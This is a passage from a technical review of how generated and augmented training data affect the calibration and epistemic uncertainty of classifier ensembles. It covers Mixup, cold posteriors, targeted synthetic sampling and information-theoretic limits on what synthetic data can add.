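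Loiseau and colleagues also trained networks to detect OOD objects. They used a diffusion model to add 42 kinds of object missing from Cityscapes, such as elephants and bathtubs, to its street scenes, and trained an existing detection method on the edited images. On real photographs of road anomalies, the smaller of two networks improved from an AUROC of 95.6% to 97.3%, and its FPR95 fell from 11.8% to 8.2%. Pasting in objects cut from real photographs gave similar results, with an AUROC of 97.8% and an FPR95 of 8.5%.

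These painted objects are examples of what the network should reject, so the improvement doesn't show what happens when someone adds more examples of the classes it should accept. The same limit applies to later work on generated outliers, such as *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) for images and *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) for text. Both found that training on generated outliers can improve detection, and the text study found that detectors trained on them sometimes generalise better than those trained on real outliers.

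### Aiming samples at disagreement

In active learning, a model's uncertainty determines which unlabelled examples a person should label next. Niemeijer, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2024), in *TSynD*, adapted this idea to generated medical images, using Monte Carlo dropout to find the uncertain ones. For each real image, their method does the following:

1. It compresses the image into a short code with an autoencoder.
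2. It decodes the code, runs the resulting image through the classifier with several dropout masks, and computes the mutual information.
3. It adjusts the code to increase the mutual information, repeating this 50 or 100 times.
4. It adds the final decoded image to the training batch, with the label of the original image.

Generated images fill half of every batch. Because the classifier changes as it learns, the method searches for new ones at every training step.

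Niemeijer and colleagues tested the method on six medical datasets, with 1% or 10% of the training images available to the classifier. Accuracy was higher than with real images alone in 11 of the 12 cases, by up to 5.7 percentage points. To measure the benefit of aiming the changes to the codes, they also compared the method with random changes. With 1% of the images, aimed changes gave higher accuracy on all six datasets. With 10%, they did so on three, while random changes were five percentage points better on two of the others. The gains were much larger on images deliberately altered to mislead the classifier. On retinal scans, with 10% of the training images, accuracy on these altered images rose from 3.3% to 42.8%.

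Part of the benefit may come from the autoencoder, which had learned from the full training set without labels. It could supply information missing from the 1% or 10% of that set used to train the classifier. Mutual information guided the search, but Niemeijer and colleagues measured only accuracy and did not report whether the finished classifier's mutual information matched its errors.

In *GAUDA*, Frisch, Bornberg and colleagues (2025) used a true deep ensemble of ten networks that label the pixels of surgical video frames. At regular intervals during training, they measured how much the members' predictions varied for each class on validation images. They then used a diffusion model to generate images and matching label maps for the five classes with the highest variance, and randomly swapped these into the training batches. They repeated the procedure with PHiSeg, a single network designed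 to produce varied predictions.

Frisch and colleagues measured segmentation accuracy, not uncertainty. They used intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the area that either covers. For the ensemble without ordinary augmentation, generated data raised mean IoU over classes from 0.772 to 0.789 on cataract surgery and from 0.842 to 0.860 on gallbladder surgery. *Adaptive sampling*, which adjusts how often the network sees existing training images, reached 0.780 and 0.867. Generation scored higher on the first dataset and slightly lower on the second, but higher on both when IoU was averaged over frames instead of classes.

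### Who checks the generated labels?

Generating training data where a model is uncertain will tend to lower its uncertainty there, whether or not the generated labels are right. In active learning, a person can label the uncertain example correctly. TSynD instead alters an image until the dropout passes disagree about its class, then gives the altered image the original's label. The alteration may have changed the class, so the copied label is least reliable on the images where the method uses it to resolve a disagreement.

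Training then pushes the passes towards the copied label. If that label is wrong, the passes converge on the same mistake, mutual information falls, and the search moves on to other images. This leaves a confident error in a region the sampler no longer targets. Niemeijer and colleagues see an advantage in needing no constraint to keep an image in its class, but their accuracy results can't rule out such errors in small regions.

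GAUDA's diffusion model generates a label map together with each image, which avoids copying, but nobody checks that the labels are correct. The supplement to *GAUDA* shows some generated pairs with wrong or missing labels, though only in small regions. It is worrying that, on gallbladder surgery data, GAUDA lowered the IoU for the hepatic vein, the class that the ensemble segmented worst, from 0.325 to 0.287. Adaptive sampling raised it to 0.463.

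The objection may explain this. Adaptive sampling was originally guided by validation scores, which depend on real labels, so it keeps favouring a badly segmented class until the score improves. The variance among ensemble members can fall while the class is still badly segmented. But adaptive sampling also uses only real images, and Frisch and colleagues don't report how the variance for this class changed, so this explanation is only a guess. A toy test in the supplement suggests that uncertainty is the better guide when the labels are sound. With an ensemble of 20 small dropout networks, sampling guided by their variance gave 98.5% accuracy, compared with 92.4% for sampling guided by validation accuracy.

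In *Preserve the Hard, Regenerate the Rest*, Röhrich, Gleißner and colleagues (2026) reverse the procedure to protect the labels. They find the regions of a street scene where a network's predictive entropy is highest, keep those pixels unchanged, and use a diffusion model to repaint the rest. The repainted pixels provide new surroundings but are excluded from the training loss, so the network learns only from the labels of real pixels.

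With a tenth of the Cityscapes training images, mean IoU rose from 69.60% to 71.67% after one round and to 72.24% after three. Röhrich and colleagues then tested the method without its two safeguards. The first pastes back the original pixels that the diffusion model was supposed to leave alone, because the model slightly distorts them. The second avoids counting repainted pixels under their old labels. Without both safeguards, mean IoU was 69.10%, no better than training on real images alone. Either safeguard by itself kept more than half of the gain.

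Whether targeted generation helps can depend on whether the labels still match the pixels. This study, too, measured only segmentation accuracy, and it computed entropy from a single network. Still, it suggests a sensible rule for ensembles, which is to vary the context of uncertain examples with generated data but take their labels from real data.

### Simulated data as the source of uncertainty

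Wu and Williamson instead use simulated data to estimate epistemic uncertainty. They start from the idea that we are uncertain about a model because we have seen only part of the data, and that unlimited data would leave no epistemic uncertainty. Their method simulates the missing data several times, fits a model each time, and uses the spread of the fitted models as the measure of uncertainty.

They take this from the theory of *martingale posteriors*. Write $z_{1:n}$ for the real examples, $\theta^*(z_{1:\infty})$ for the parameters that best fit an unlimited dataset, and P for a rule that predicts future examples from those seen so far. The distribution over parameters is then

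$$\pi_n(\theta)=\int \theta^*(z_{1:\infty})\;dP(z_{n+1:\infty}\mid z_{1:n}).$$

The Gaussian example from the previous section shows how this can work. Start from its 100 real measurements, with average $\bar x$. Draw the 101st from a Gaussian centred on $\bar x$, update the average, draw the 102nd from a Gaussian centred on the new average, and continue. The k-th measurement shifts the average by a random amount with variance $1/k^2$, so the final average has variance

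$$\sum_{k=101}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k^2}\approx 0.00995,$$

and a standard deviation of about 0.1. That is the correct standard error for 100 real points. Here an unlimited amount of generated data reproduces the uncertainty, where before it made the uncertainty disappear.

The reversal happens because the generator keeps updating. Chance variation in the early draws affects all the later ones, so each simulation ends up with a different generator. If the generator instead stays centred on the original $\bar x$, every simulation's average converges to $\bar x$ and the spread shrinks to zero, even though every simulation contains different points. Ensemble members therefore need data from different generators, as in the Deep Generative Ensemble, not just different samples from one generator.

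Seen this way, an ordinary deep ensemble assumes that all future data will repeat the existing examples. Wu and Williamson show that, under certain conditions, giving each member its own random weights on the real examples doesn't help, because a large network that fits every example perfectly reaches a solution the ordinary ensemble could also have reached. On handwritten digits, starting from the same pretrained networks, the two methods had identical accuracy, and their calibration errors were 0.40% and 0.41%. This narrows the case for the bootstrap, because reweighting alone may do nothing for large networks, but a generator refitted to each resample would also give them different examples to fit.

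Wu and Williamson's method, MixupMP, trains each ensemble member on a random stream of cropped and flipped real images together with Mixup blends. A parameter r sets the weight of the blends relative to the real images, and r = 0 gives an ordinary deep ensemble. A version that needs less compute trains a single network on such a stream and applies Monte Carlo dropout. They compared ensembles of four networks and dropout models with 20 forward passes.

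| Method | CIFAR-10 log loss | CIFAR-10 ECE (%) | CIFAR-100 log loss | CIFAR-100 ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.109 | 0.78 | 0.641 | 3.14 |
| MixupMP, r = 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.46 | 0.613 | 3.95 |
| MixupMP, r = 1 | 0.085 | 1.67 | 0.555 | 5.49 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.132 | 1.46 | 0.745 | 3.69 |
| MixupMP with dropout, r = 0.1 | 0.115 | 0.42 | 0.708 | 3.39 |
| MixupMP with dropout, r = 1 | 0.101 | 1.21 | 0.642 | 4.21 |

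Accuracy rose in every comparison, and log loss fell. Bayes risk depends only on the data, so a lower log loss on the same test images means lower regret. For the CIFAR-100 ensemble with r = 1, regret fell by about 0.09 nats. The error standard would therefore justify some fall in mutual information, but Wu and Williamson did not measure mutual information. A small share of blends improved calibration on CIFAR-10 for both methods, but on CIFAR-100 the plain deep ensemble was better calibrated than either version of MixupMP.

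The algorithm also departs from the theory, which gives each simulated future its own random weights so that futures differ in their underlying distribution. For simplicity, Wu and Williamson replace these weights with their averages, so every member draws from the same fixed distribution. As in the Gaussian example with a fixed generator, different draws should add less and less disagreement as training goes on. Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from random initialisation, as in a deep ensemble, and the better predictions may come more from regularisation.

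On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, MixupMP's predictive entropy rose with the severity of the corruption, and a larger r gave higher entropy at the same severity. This is useful for warning of corrupted inputs, but the higher entropy does not necessarily reflect more disagreement between ensemble members, since training on blended images also makes each member less confident by itself.

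## The view that augmentation makes ensembles too uncertain

Mixup, which trains on blended images, lowers each ensemble member's confidence, sometimes too much. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, found that it made ensembles more accurate but worse calibrated. On ordinary test images, the ensembles became under-confident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied. Critics of generated data fear the opposite problem, overconfidence. The under-confidence has a different cause, which may or may not be present when the extra examples come from a generator.

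### Mixup in three kinds of ensemble

Wen and colleagues trained one network design on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as deep ensembles of four networks, as Monte Carlo dropout with 20 passes, and as BatchEnsemble with four members. BatchEnsemble needs less computing, and its members share most of their weights, with a small adjustment for each. Mixup raised both accuracy and calibration error for all three methods on both datasets. The table shows the results for deep ensembles and BatchEnsemble, including a BatchEnsemble test on ImageNet. Its last column is for CAMixup, a correction explained below.

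| Ensemble | Dataset | Accuracy (%), no Mixup | Accuracy (%), Mixup | ECE (%), no Mixup | ECE (%), Mixup | ECE (%), CAMixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | CIFAR-10 | 96.66 | 97.11 | 0.78 | 6.15 | 1.92 |
| Deep ensemble | CIFAR-100 | 82.7 | 83.90 | 2.1 | 9.42 | 5.22 |
| BatchEnsemble | CIFAR-10 | 96.22 | 96.98 | 1.8 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| BatchEnsemble | CIFAR-100 | 81.85 | 83.12 | 2.8 | 9.7 | 2.3 |
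| BatchEnsemble | ImageNet | 77.0 | 77.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Wen and colleagues also compared accuracy with confidence bin by bin, because ECE does not show whether a model is over-confident or under-confident. Only the models trained with Mixup had higher accuracy than confidence, and the gap was larger for the ensemble than for a single network trained the same way. Mixup usually improves calibration in single networks, as *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) reports, because they tend to be over-confident without it.

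The amount of augmentation also matters. *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) found that a single classifier's confidence drops rapidly as Mixup becomes stronger, until the classifier is under-confident. Wu and Williamson gave the mixed images only a tenth of the weight of the real images and improved the calibration of a deep ensemble on CIFAR-10.

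### Why confidence falls twice

Averaging lowers confidence by itself. The probability that an ensemble gives its top class can't exceed the average of the members' own top probabilities:

$$\max_c \bar p_c \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_c p_{m,c}.$$

The two sides are equal only if some class is a top choice of every member. Averaging also tends to raise accuracy, because the members' mistakes partly cancel. Both changes improve calibration when the members are over-confident and worsen it when they are already well calibrated.

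As an invented example, suppose single networks are right 90% of the time and 95% confident on average. An ensemble of them might be right 92% of the time with 92% confidence, which is well calibrated. Now suppose networks trained with Mixup are right 91% of the time with 88% confidence, so they are underconfident by 3 points. Their ensemble might be right 93% of the time with 85% confidence, which makes it underconfident by 8 points.

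Wen and colleagues blame the soft labels. CIFAR images are rarely ambiguous, so training on a label like (0.7, 0.3) makes the network less confident than it should be. They checked this with label smoothing, which leaves the images unchanged and moves a fraction of each label's probability from the true class to the others. This also worsened the calibration of all three kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10, particularly when the fraction was 0.2 or more, so the effect does not require blended images.

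Lower confidence is useful where a model would otherwise be overconfident. On corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, Mixup reduced the deep ensemble's calibration error from 9.8% to 8.0% for CIFAR-10 and from 13.8% to 8.9% for CIFAR-100.

"Too uncertain" here refers to total uncertainty. Wen and colleagues did not measure mutual information, and softer labels may well reduce it. Suppose two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and label smoothing with a fraction of 0.2 over the two classes changes their outputs exactly as it changes the labels. They then predict (0.82, 0.18) and (0.18, 0.82). Predictive entropy stays at 0.693 nats, but mutual information falls from 0.368 to 0.222. On an input where both members predict (0.9, 0.1), predictive entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.471 nats and mutual information stays at zero. The same change in training can therefore make an ensemble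 under-confident on familiar inputs and lower its estimate of epistemic uncertainty on inputs where its members disagree.

### Switching Mixup off class by class

Wen and colleagues propose a correction, CAMixup, that applies Mixup only to classes on which the model is too confident. After each pass through the training data, it compares accuracy with average confidence for every class on held-out real images. The next pass uses Mixup only on classes where confidence is at least as high as accuracy. In a BatchEnsemble trained on CIFAR-10, CAMixup used Mixup on cats and dogs in more than 80% of passes and on cars and ships in fewer than 10%.

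CAMixup made BatchEnsemble better calibrated than it had been without any Mixup, while lowering accuracy by at most about 0.1 points compared with ordinary Mixup. On ImageNet, where Mixup had hardly harmed calibration, CAMixup still reduced ECE from 2.1% to 1.5%. It only partly solved the problem for deep ensembles, whose calibration error on both CIFAR datasets remained more than twice what it was without Mixup. Wen and colleagues leave the rest of the problem open.

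Wen and colleagues also tried AugMix, which combines an image with several randomly transformed versions of itself and keeps the original label. If soft labels are the only problem, AugMix should not harm calibration. With deep ensembles, it lowered ECE from 0.78% to 0.59% on CIFAR-10 but raised it from 2.1% to 5.13% on CIFAR-100, so keeping the original label does not guarantee good calibration. Wen and colleagues say that AugMix does not cause under-confidence, so the rise may have another cause, possibly the penalty that AugMix adds to the loss when a network's predictions differ between versions of an image.

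### Generated samples with soft or wrong labels

The Mixup result applies only partly to generated samples, because most have one definite label, but some have soft labels. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) uses a pretrained diffusion model to generate images that mix two classes, and labels each with the proportions of the mixture. It aims to improve calibration, and argues that Mixup's overlaid images are too unrealistic for a network to apply what it learns from them to real photographs. The soft labels are correct if the generated images really are ambiguous. But averaging the networks' predictions would still lower confidence a second time, so a good result for one network would not show that an ensemble is well calibrated.

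Randomly wrong labels have much the same effect as soft ones. Suppose a user adds three generated images for every real one, and a fifth of the generated labels are wrong at random between two classes. Real labels are always right. Across the whole pool, 15% of labels are wrong, and the prediction that minimises the log loss gives the correct class a probability of 0.85. Members that all learn this value will be about 15 points under-confident on real images. They will show 0.423 nats of apparent aleatoric uncertainty and no mutual information. (A large network can memorise individual wrong labels instead, and then the outcome is harder to predict.)

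Systematic labeling errors have the opposite effect. If the generator gives nearly every image in some region the same wrong label, the ensemble members learn to predict that label confidently, as pessimists about generated data expect. The same number of wrong labels can therefore make an ensemble too certain or too uncertain, depending on how the errors are spread.

### How much should a copy count?

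Research on *Bayesian neural networks*, which try to sample network weights from the posterior, suggests a second way augmentation could cause excess uncertainty. The width of the posterior depends on the number of observations, and augmentation makes it unclear how many to count.

Let θ now stand for the network's weights. Replace each of n real inputs with K transformed copies $x_{i1},\dots,x_{iK}$, all with the original label $y_i$, and give the log-likelihood of every copy the same weight w:

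$$\log p(\theta\mid D)=\text{constant}+\log p(\theta)+w\sum_{i,j}\log p(y_i\mid x_{ij},\theta).$$

With w = 1, every copy counts as a full observation. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* that standard practice gives w = 1/K. The usual sampling algorithm picks one random copy of an image at each step but still treats the dataset as having n examples. On average, it uses the mean of the log-likelihoods over the copies, which gives each copy a weight of 1/K.

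Neither choice is right in general. Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022), in *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, worked out the correct weight for estimating a Gaussian mean. If the measurements have variance $\sigma^2$ and each copy adds fresh noise of variance $\sigma_\eta^2$, then

$$w=\frac{\sigma_\eta^2+\sigma^2}{\sigma_\eta^2+K\sigma^2}.$$

Take 100 measurements with σ = 1, nine noisy copies of each, and a flat prior. The formula gives these posterior standard deviations for the mean:

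| Standard deviation of the added noise | Correct | w = 1/9 (loss averaged over copies) | w = 1 (every copy counted in full) | Correct w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical copies) | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.141 | 0.047 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.141 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.56 |

Giving every copy full weight makes the posterior too narrow in every row, the same error that shrank the reported uncertainty in the pooled Gaussian example. Averaging the loss over copies gives exactly the right posterior when the copies are identical, but when they differ it gives them too little weight and makes the posterior too wide, by a factor of 2.2 in the last row.

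Kapoor and colleagues found signs of undercounting in real networks. They sampled the weights of a network on CIFAR-10, and augmentation worsened its fit to the original training images across a wide range of settings. The remedy is a *cold posterior*, which raises the posterior to a power 1/T, with the temperature T below 1, to sharpen it again. If undercounting is the problem, more varied augmentation should need a lower temperature, and it did in their tests. Log loss on test images was best at T = 1 for simple flips, between 0.01 and 0.1 for crops, and at 0.0001 or below for AugMix.

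These results are for Bayesian samplers and do not transfer directly to deep ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout. Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024) point out in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* that a cold posterior becomes a deep ensemble as T approaches zero. The sampling noise vanishes, and each run settles on a peak of the posterior. Multiplying every example's weight w by the same constant rescales the training loss without moving its minimum, though it changes the loss's strength relative to any penalty on large network weights. Undercounting all examples equally should therefore have little effect on a deep ensemble. The same probably holds for Monte Carlo dropout, since the user fixes the dropout rate.

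### The dispute over cold posteriors

If a Bayesian model is correct, a posterior temperature of T = 1 should give the best predictions. In practice, image classifiers often do better with a much colder posterior (T well below 1). In repeated experiments, this *cold posterior effect* mostly vanished when researchers turned augmentation off, so the handling of augmented data seemed the likely cause.

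Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, argue against both counting augmented copies as separate observations and averaging their log-likelihoods. The copies aren't separate observations, they say, because a person labelled only the original. There is also no correct number of copies, because an image has infinitely many small rotations and counting them all would overwhelm the prior. Averaging the log-likelihoods may not give a valid probability distribution. If a network predicts (0.9, 0.1) for one copy and (0.1, 0.9) for another, averaging the logarithms and exponentiating gives each class a value of 0.3, and the two values sum to 0.6 instead of 1.

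Nabarro and colleagues averaged the predictions over the copies instead, which gives a valid (0.5, 0.5) in that example. They sampled networks on CIFAR-10 with eight copies per image, and a cold posterior still predicted better, except in one variant that performed worst. They conclude that an invalid likelihood can't explain the effect, and point to the prior or to the way people assemble benchmark datasets. When several annotators have to agree on a label before an image enters a dataset, each label provides more evidence than a single observation would.

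Bachmann and colleagues accept that copies are not independent but dispute Nabarro and colleagues' model. They argue that it treats the transformed images as hidden causes of the original, when the original comes first and the copies inherit its errors. On their account, K copies of one image count as between one and K observations, and their total weight stays finite even as K goes to infinity. With σ and $\sigma_\eta$ both equal to 1, that weight approaches two. Each copy has twice the variance of the original, so in the limit all the copies together carry exactly as much information as one original.

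This account also explains why the correction has to widen the posterior when a calculation starts by counting every copy in full, but narrow it when the calculation starts from n observations, as standard code does. Bachmann and colleagues tested the idea with networks designed to be almost insensitive to flips and quarter turns. Such copies should give these networks almost no new information, and counting each original once was indeed close to optimal. Adding random rotations of up to ten degrees, to which the networks were sensitive, moved the optimum clearly away from that count. Their proof is exact only for simple cases, and they describe a single temperature as an approximation elsewhere.

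Their account fits the experiments better than the idea that augmentation is irrelevant, but it doesn't refute Nabarro and colleagues' finding that cooling can help even when the likelihood is valid. Kapoor and colleagues reply that a valid likelihood may still be the wrong one. They think standard classifiers assume far too much label noise. With 100 classes and a uniform prior over the class probabilities, one observed label raises the expected probability of that class to only 2/101, or about 2%. Counting the label 100 times raises it to 50.5%.

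Later work allows for several causes of the cold posterior effect. Marek and colleagues accept that standard augmentation undercounts the data and causes underfitting, but they take Nabarro and colleagues' result as a sign that other factors contribute. They also built a prior that favours confident predictions on the training images, which nearly matched a cold posterior without changing the temperature. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) derives conditions under which augmentation strengthens the effect, namely when the augmented data carry more information about the process that produced the real data. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) chooses the temperature from the data without addressing the cause.

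Both sides of this dispute agree that an artificial example should not automatically count as a full observation. The exact formula of Bachmann and colleagues does not apply to generated samples, because each one depends on the whole real dataset through the generator and not on one original. But a user can still choose the weight of a generated sample relative to a real one, and for ensembles this choice does move the minimum of the loss. In single networks, Zhang and colleagues found that pooling real and generated images with equal weight harmed OOD detection, while counting each generated image as one eightieth of a real one improved it.

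### A different augmentation for each member

Another approach is to vary the augmentation between members to make them disagree more. Stickland and Murray (2020), in *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, tried this with a four-member BatchEnsemble. With AugMix, each member received transformations of a different severity, from 1 to 4, while all four members of the comparison ensemble received severity 3. They ran similar comparisons for small perturbations that increase the training loss and for randomly skipping layers during training.

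| Augmentation | Severity | ECE (%), CIFAR-10 | ECE (%), CIFAR-100 | ECE (%), corrupted CIFAR-10 | ECE (%), corrupted CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.57 | 5.04 | 13.2 | 19.9 |
| AugMix | same | 1.48 | 4.76 | 4.39 | 10.7 |
| AugMix | different | 1.41 | 4.69 | 4.30 | 10.2 |
| Loss-increasing perturbations | same | 1.34 | 4.49 | 14.3 | 19.9 |
| Loss-increasing perturbations | different | 1.29 | 4.75 | 13.2 | 18.9 |
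| Skipped layers | same | 1.70 | 9.91 | 15.6 | 28.7 |
| Skipped layers | different | 1.45 | 8.50 | 14.2 | 24.7 |

Giving ensemble members different augmentation severities lowered calibration error in every comparison on corrupted images and in all but one on ordinary images. The gains were mostly small. On corrupted CIFAR-10, AugMix cut ECE from 13.2% to 4.39%, and varying its severity removed only another 0.09 points. That comparison also changed the average severity from 3 to 2.5. Skipping layers gave worse calibration on corrupted images than no augmentation, with or without variation between members.

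Exempting one training image in eight from AugMix also helped, lowering calibration error on ordinary images from 1.38% to 1.26% for CIFAR-10 and from 5.07% to 4.47% for CIFAR-100. Stickland and Murray argue that a model needs to see some images exactly like those it must be calibrated on, which would also be a reason to keep real examples in a pool of generated ones.

Stickland and Murray's method resembles the Deep Generative Ensemble, but the variation in a Deep Generative Ensemble comes from its generators, which tend to differ more when real data are scarce. In Stickland and Murray's method, the user chooses severities of 1 to 4, which stay the same whether the real dataset has 500 images or 50,000. The two researchers did not measure disagreement between members, but if it rose, part of the rise would reflect the chosen severities rather than a shortage of data.

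## Whether generated samples add information about the real data

How much epistemic uncertainty should fall depends on how much information the generated samples add about the real distribution. If a thousand generated patients added as much information as a thousand more real ones, training on them should reduce an ensemble's uncertainty by the same amount. If they add no information, uncertainty should fall only as far as they help the ensemble make better use of the data it already had.

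### A generator fitted only to the user's data

Write P for the real distribution, D for n real examples drawn from it, and S for samples from a generator fitted to D alone. P influences S only through D, so for anyone who already has D, S reveals nothing more about P. In information theory, I(A; B) is the amount that one variable reveals about another, and the chain rule gives

$$I(P;D,S)=I(P;D)+I(P;S\mid D)=I(P;D),$$

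because the middle term is zero. This is a case of the *data processing inequality*, which holds that no processing of data can increase what it reveals about its source. *Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics* (2020) derives the result for GANs in particle physics, and it holds whatever prior one starts from. A Bayesian who knew where S came from would have the same posterior before and after seeing it.

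Unlike an ideal Bayesian, a neural network misses some of the information in its training data, and a generator's built-in assumptions can help it recover some of that information. For example, we can use 100 measurements from a Gaussian with a known standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean to estimate the share of values above 2. If the true mean is zero, the true share is 2.3%, and counting the measurements above 2 gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. If we instead fit the mean, draw 9,900 samples from the fitted Gaussian, and count over all 10,000 values, the standard error drops to 0.56 percentage points. Counting alone would need about 700 real measurements to match that.

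This gain comes from the Gaussian assumption, which makes all 100 measurements informative about the tail, not just the two or three that land there. (The same assumption gained nothing in the earlier pooled example because a plain average already uses every measurement fully.) But anyone who treats the 10,000 synthetic points as real will report a standard error of 0.15 points. That reduces the reported uncertainty by a factor of 10, when the actual error fell only by a factor of 2.7.

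More real data does not remove the error caused by assuming the wrong distribution. If the measurements come from a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation, 3.0% of values lie above 2, but the fitted Gaussian will keep giving about 2.3% however many real measurements it is fitted to.

*Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (Huang, Harris and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gain and a similar limit in molecular simulation. Generators trained on 0.1 nanoseconds of simulated motion gave statistical estimates about as accurate as those from 0.25 to 0.50 nanoseconds of direct simulation. Adding generated trajectories reduced the error at first, but beyond a certain number the error levelled off or rose.

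### Accuracy without outside data

Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, measured how much image classifiers benefit from generators trained only on the classifiers' own training images. They used six datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), DermaMNIST (skin lesions) and BloodMNIST (blood cells). The four generators were a variational autoencoder, two kinds of diffusion model (DDPM and VP-SDE), and flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion and learns to turn noise into images along simple paths. Kua and Song trained four classifier designs from scratch on the real images plus the generated ones, at mixing ratios from 0.2 to 8.

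The table gives accuracy on real test images at a ratio of 8. The changes are in percentage points and span DDPM, VP-SDE and flow matching.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10, real only (%) | Change | CIFAR-100, real only (%) | Change | DermaMNIST, real only (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.85 | −0.7 to −0.1 | 76.66 | −1.4 to +0.5 | 78.35 | −1.1 to +4.5 |
| Swin-T | 87.67 | +5.4 to +5.7 | 58.66 | +11.6 to +13.6 | 77.34 | −3.7 to −1.0 |
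| ViT | 85.44 | +7.2 to +7.9 | 58.69 | +12.6 to +14.4 | 77.64 | −5.0 to −2.0 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 82.52 | +9.2 to +9.4 | 41.92 | +21.8 to +24.5 | 74.13 | −4.8 to −1.3 |

These figures overstate what the generators contribute. Kua and Song fixed the number of passes through the training set, so a classifier at a ratio of 8 made nine times as many weight updates as the real-only model. For comparison, they also trained classifiers with the same number of ordinary transformed copies of real images (distorted, shifted, cropped or flipped) in place of generated images, which kept the number of updates the same. At a ratio of 1 on CIFAR-10, DDPM images raised ViT's accuracy by 3.4 points and transformed copies raised it by 2.2. For ResNet-18, transformed copies raised accuracy from 94.85% to 95.11%, while all four generators lowered it. Kua and Song conclude that ordinary transformations achieve most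 of the largest gains.

On DermaMNIST at a ratio of 8, transformed copies helped all four classifiers, whereas DDPM images hurt all four. The one striking success there for generated images was ResNet-18 with VP-SDE, which reached 82.83% accuracy, against 80.42% with transformed copies. The standard deviation between runs on this dataset was up to 1.8 points, so that lead is uncertain.

### A bound on the error

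Kua and Song interpret these results through an upper bound on *excess risk*, which is how far a classifier's error rate on real data lies above the lowest rate its design could achieve. Let $\hat f$ be the trained classifier, $f^*$ the best classifier of that design, R the error rate on real data, and G the generator's distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to constant factors,

$$R(\hat f)-R(f^*)\;\lesssim\;\frac{2m}{n+m}\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,G)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n+m}}+\text{stability}+\text{dependence}+\text{training error}.$$

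- The first term is a charge for the distance between the real and generated distributions. The *total variation distance* $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and G give to the same event, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Its weight rises from 0 towards 2 as generated samples come to dominate.
- The second term is the credit for a larger training set. It shrinks as n + m grows, and shrinks most when n is small.
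- The stability terms measure how much the classifier changes when one training example changes. The dependence term measures how much the generator's output changes when one real example changes, which is as close as the bound comes to generator uncertainty. Kua and Song did not estimate either.
- The training error is the error rate on the mixed training set.

A second result is that adding generated samples can't lower the error rate by more than the real-only model's excess risk, which is at most its error rate. On CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt-V2 has an error rate of 17.48% and ResNet-18 has 5.15%, so ConvNeXt-V2 had more room to improve, and it did improve more. On DermaMNIST, however, ResNet-18 was the most accurate classifier and gained the most from VP-SDE and flow matching.

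A classifier's error rates on real and generated images can differ by at most $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$, so Kua and Song estimated the distance using the largest difference they observed, which is a lower bound. On CIFAR-10, this estimate was 0.77 for the variational autoencoder, which also helped least, and between 0.03 and 0.10 for the other three generators. Generators with larger estimates tended to help less on five of the six datasets.

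The bound explains such orderings but not the size of the effects. At a ratio of 8 on CIFAR-10, with δ = 0.05 and constants ignored, the term that lowers the bound is about 0.005, and the term that raises it is at least 0.053 for VP-SDE. The upper limit on the error therefore rises, yet ViT's accuracy with those images rose by 7.3 points. The two results are consistent because an upper limit can rise while the error falls.

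The true distance is probably much larger than these estimates. In *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish real CIFAR-10 images from the output of a strong diffusion model, with more than 98% accuracy. With equal numbers of each kind, that accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least 0.96, which would make the bound useless. Yet the same kind of generated images improved their image classifiers. Total variation includes every detectable difference, even traces in pixel texture that are unrelated to the label. The gap in error rates that Kua and Song measured may be the better guide. Their proof for the best possible classifiers uses such a gap and replaces it with total variation only in the last step.

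Wang and colleagues report that generated images consistently helped, even with a strong classifier, which conflicts with the losses for ResNet-18. Generator quality may explain part of the conflict. Kua and Song note that their DDPM scored 11.0 on a standard measure of distance from real images (lower is better), compared with about 3.2 for a separately tuned model.

None of these experiments measured epistemic uncertainty, so they can't show whether an ensemble would become too certain. Kua and Song trained each generator only once for each dataset and amount of real data. Their three runs per setting varied the classifier's training and the choice of generated images, so the reported standard deviations don't include variation from retraining the generator. They also say they can't separate the value of restating the training set from the value of the generator's assumptions about images.

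### Generators that learned from other data

A generator pretrained on outside data can provide new information about P, because its output depends on more than D. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) states that synthetic data can add information only if the pipeline receives outside input correlated with the real source. Pretraining data is one such input, and an expert's corrections to the generated labels are another. In either case, an ensemble may become more certain than D alone would allow and still meet the error standard.

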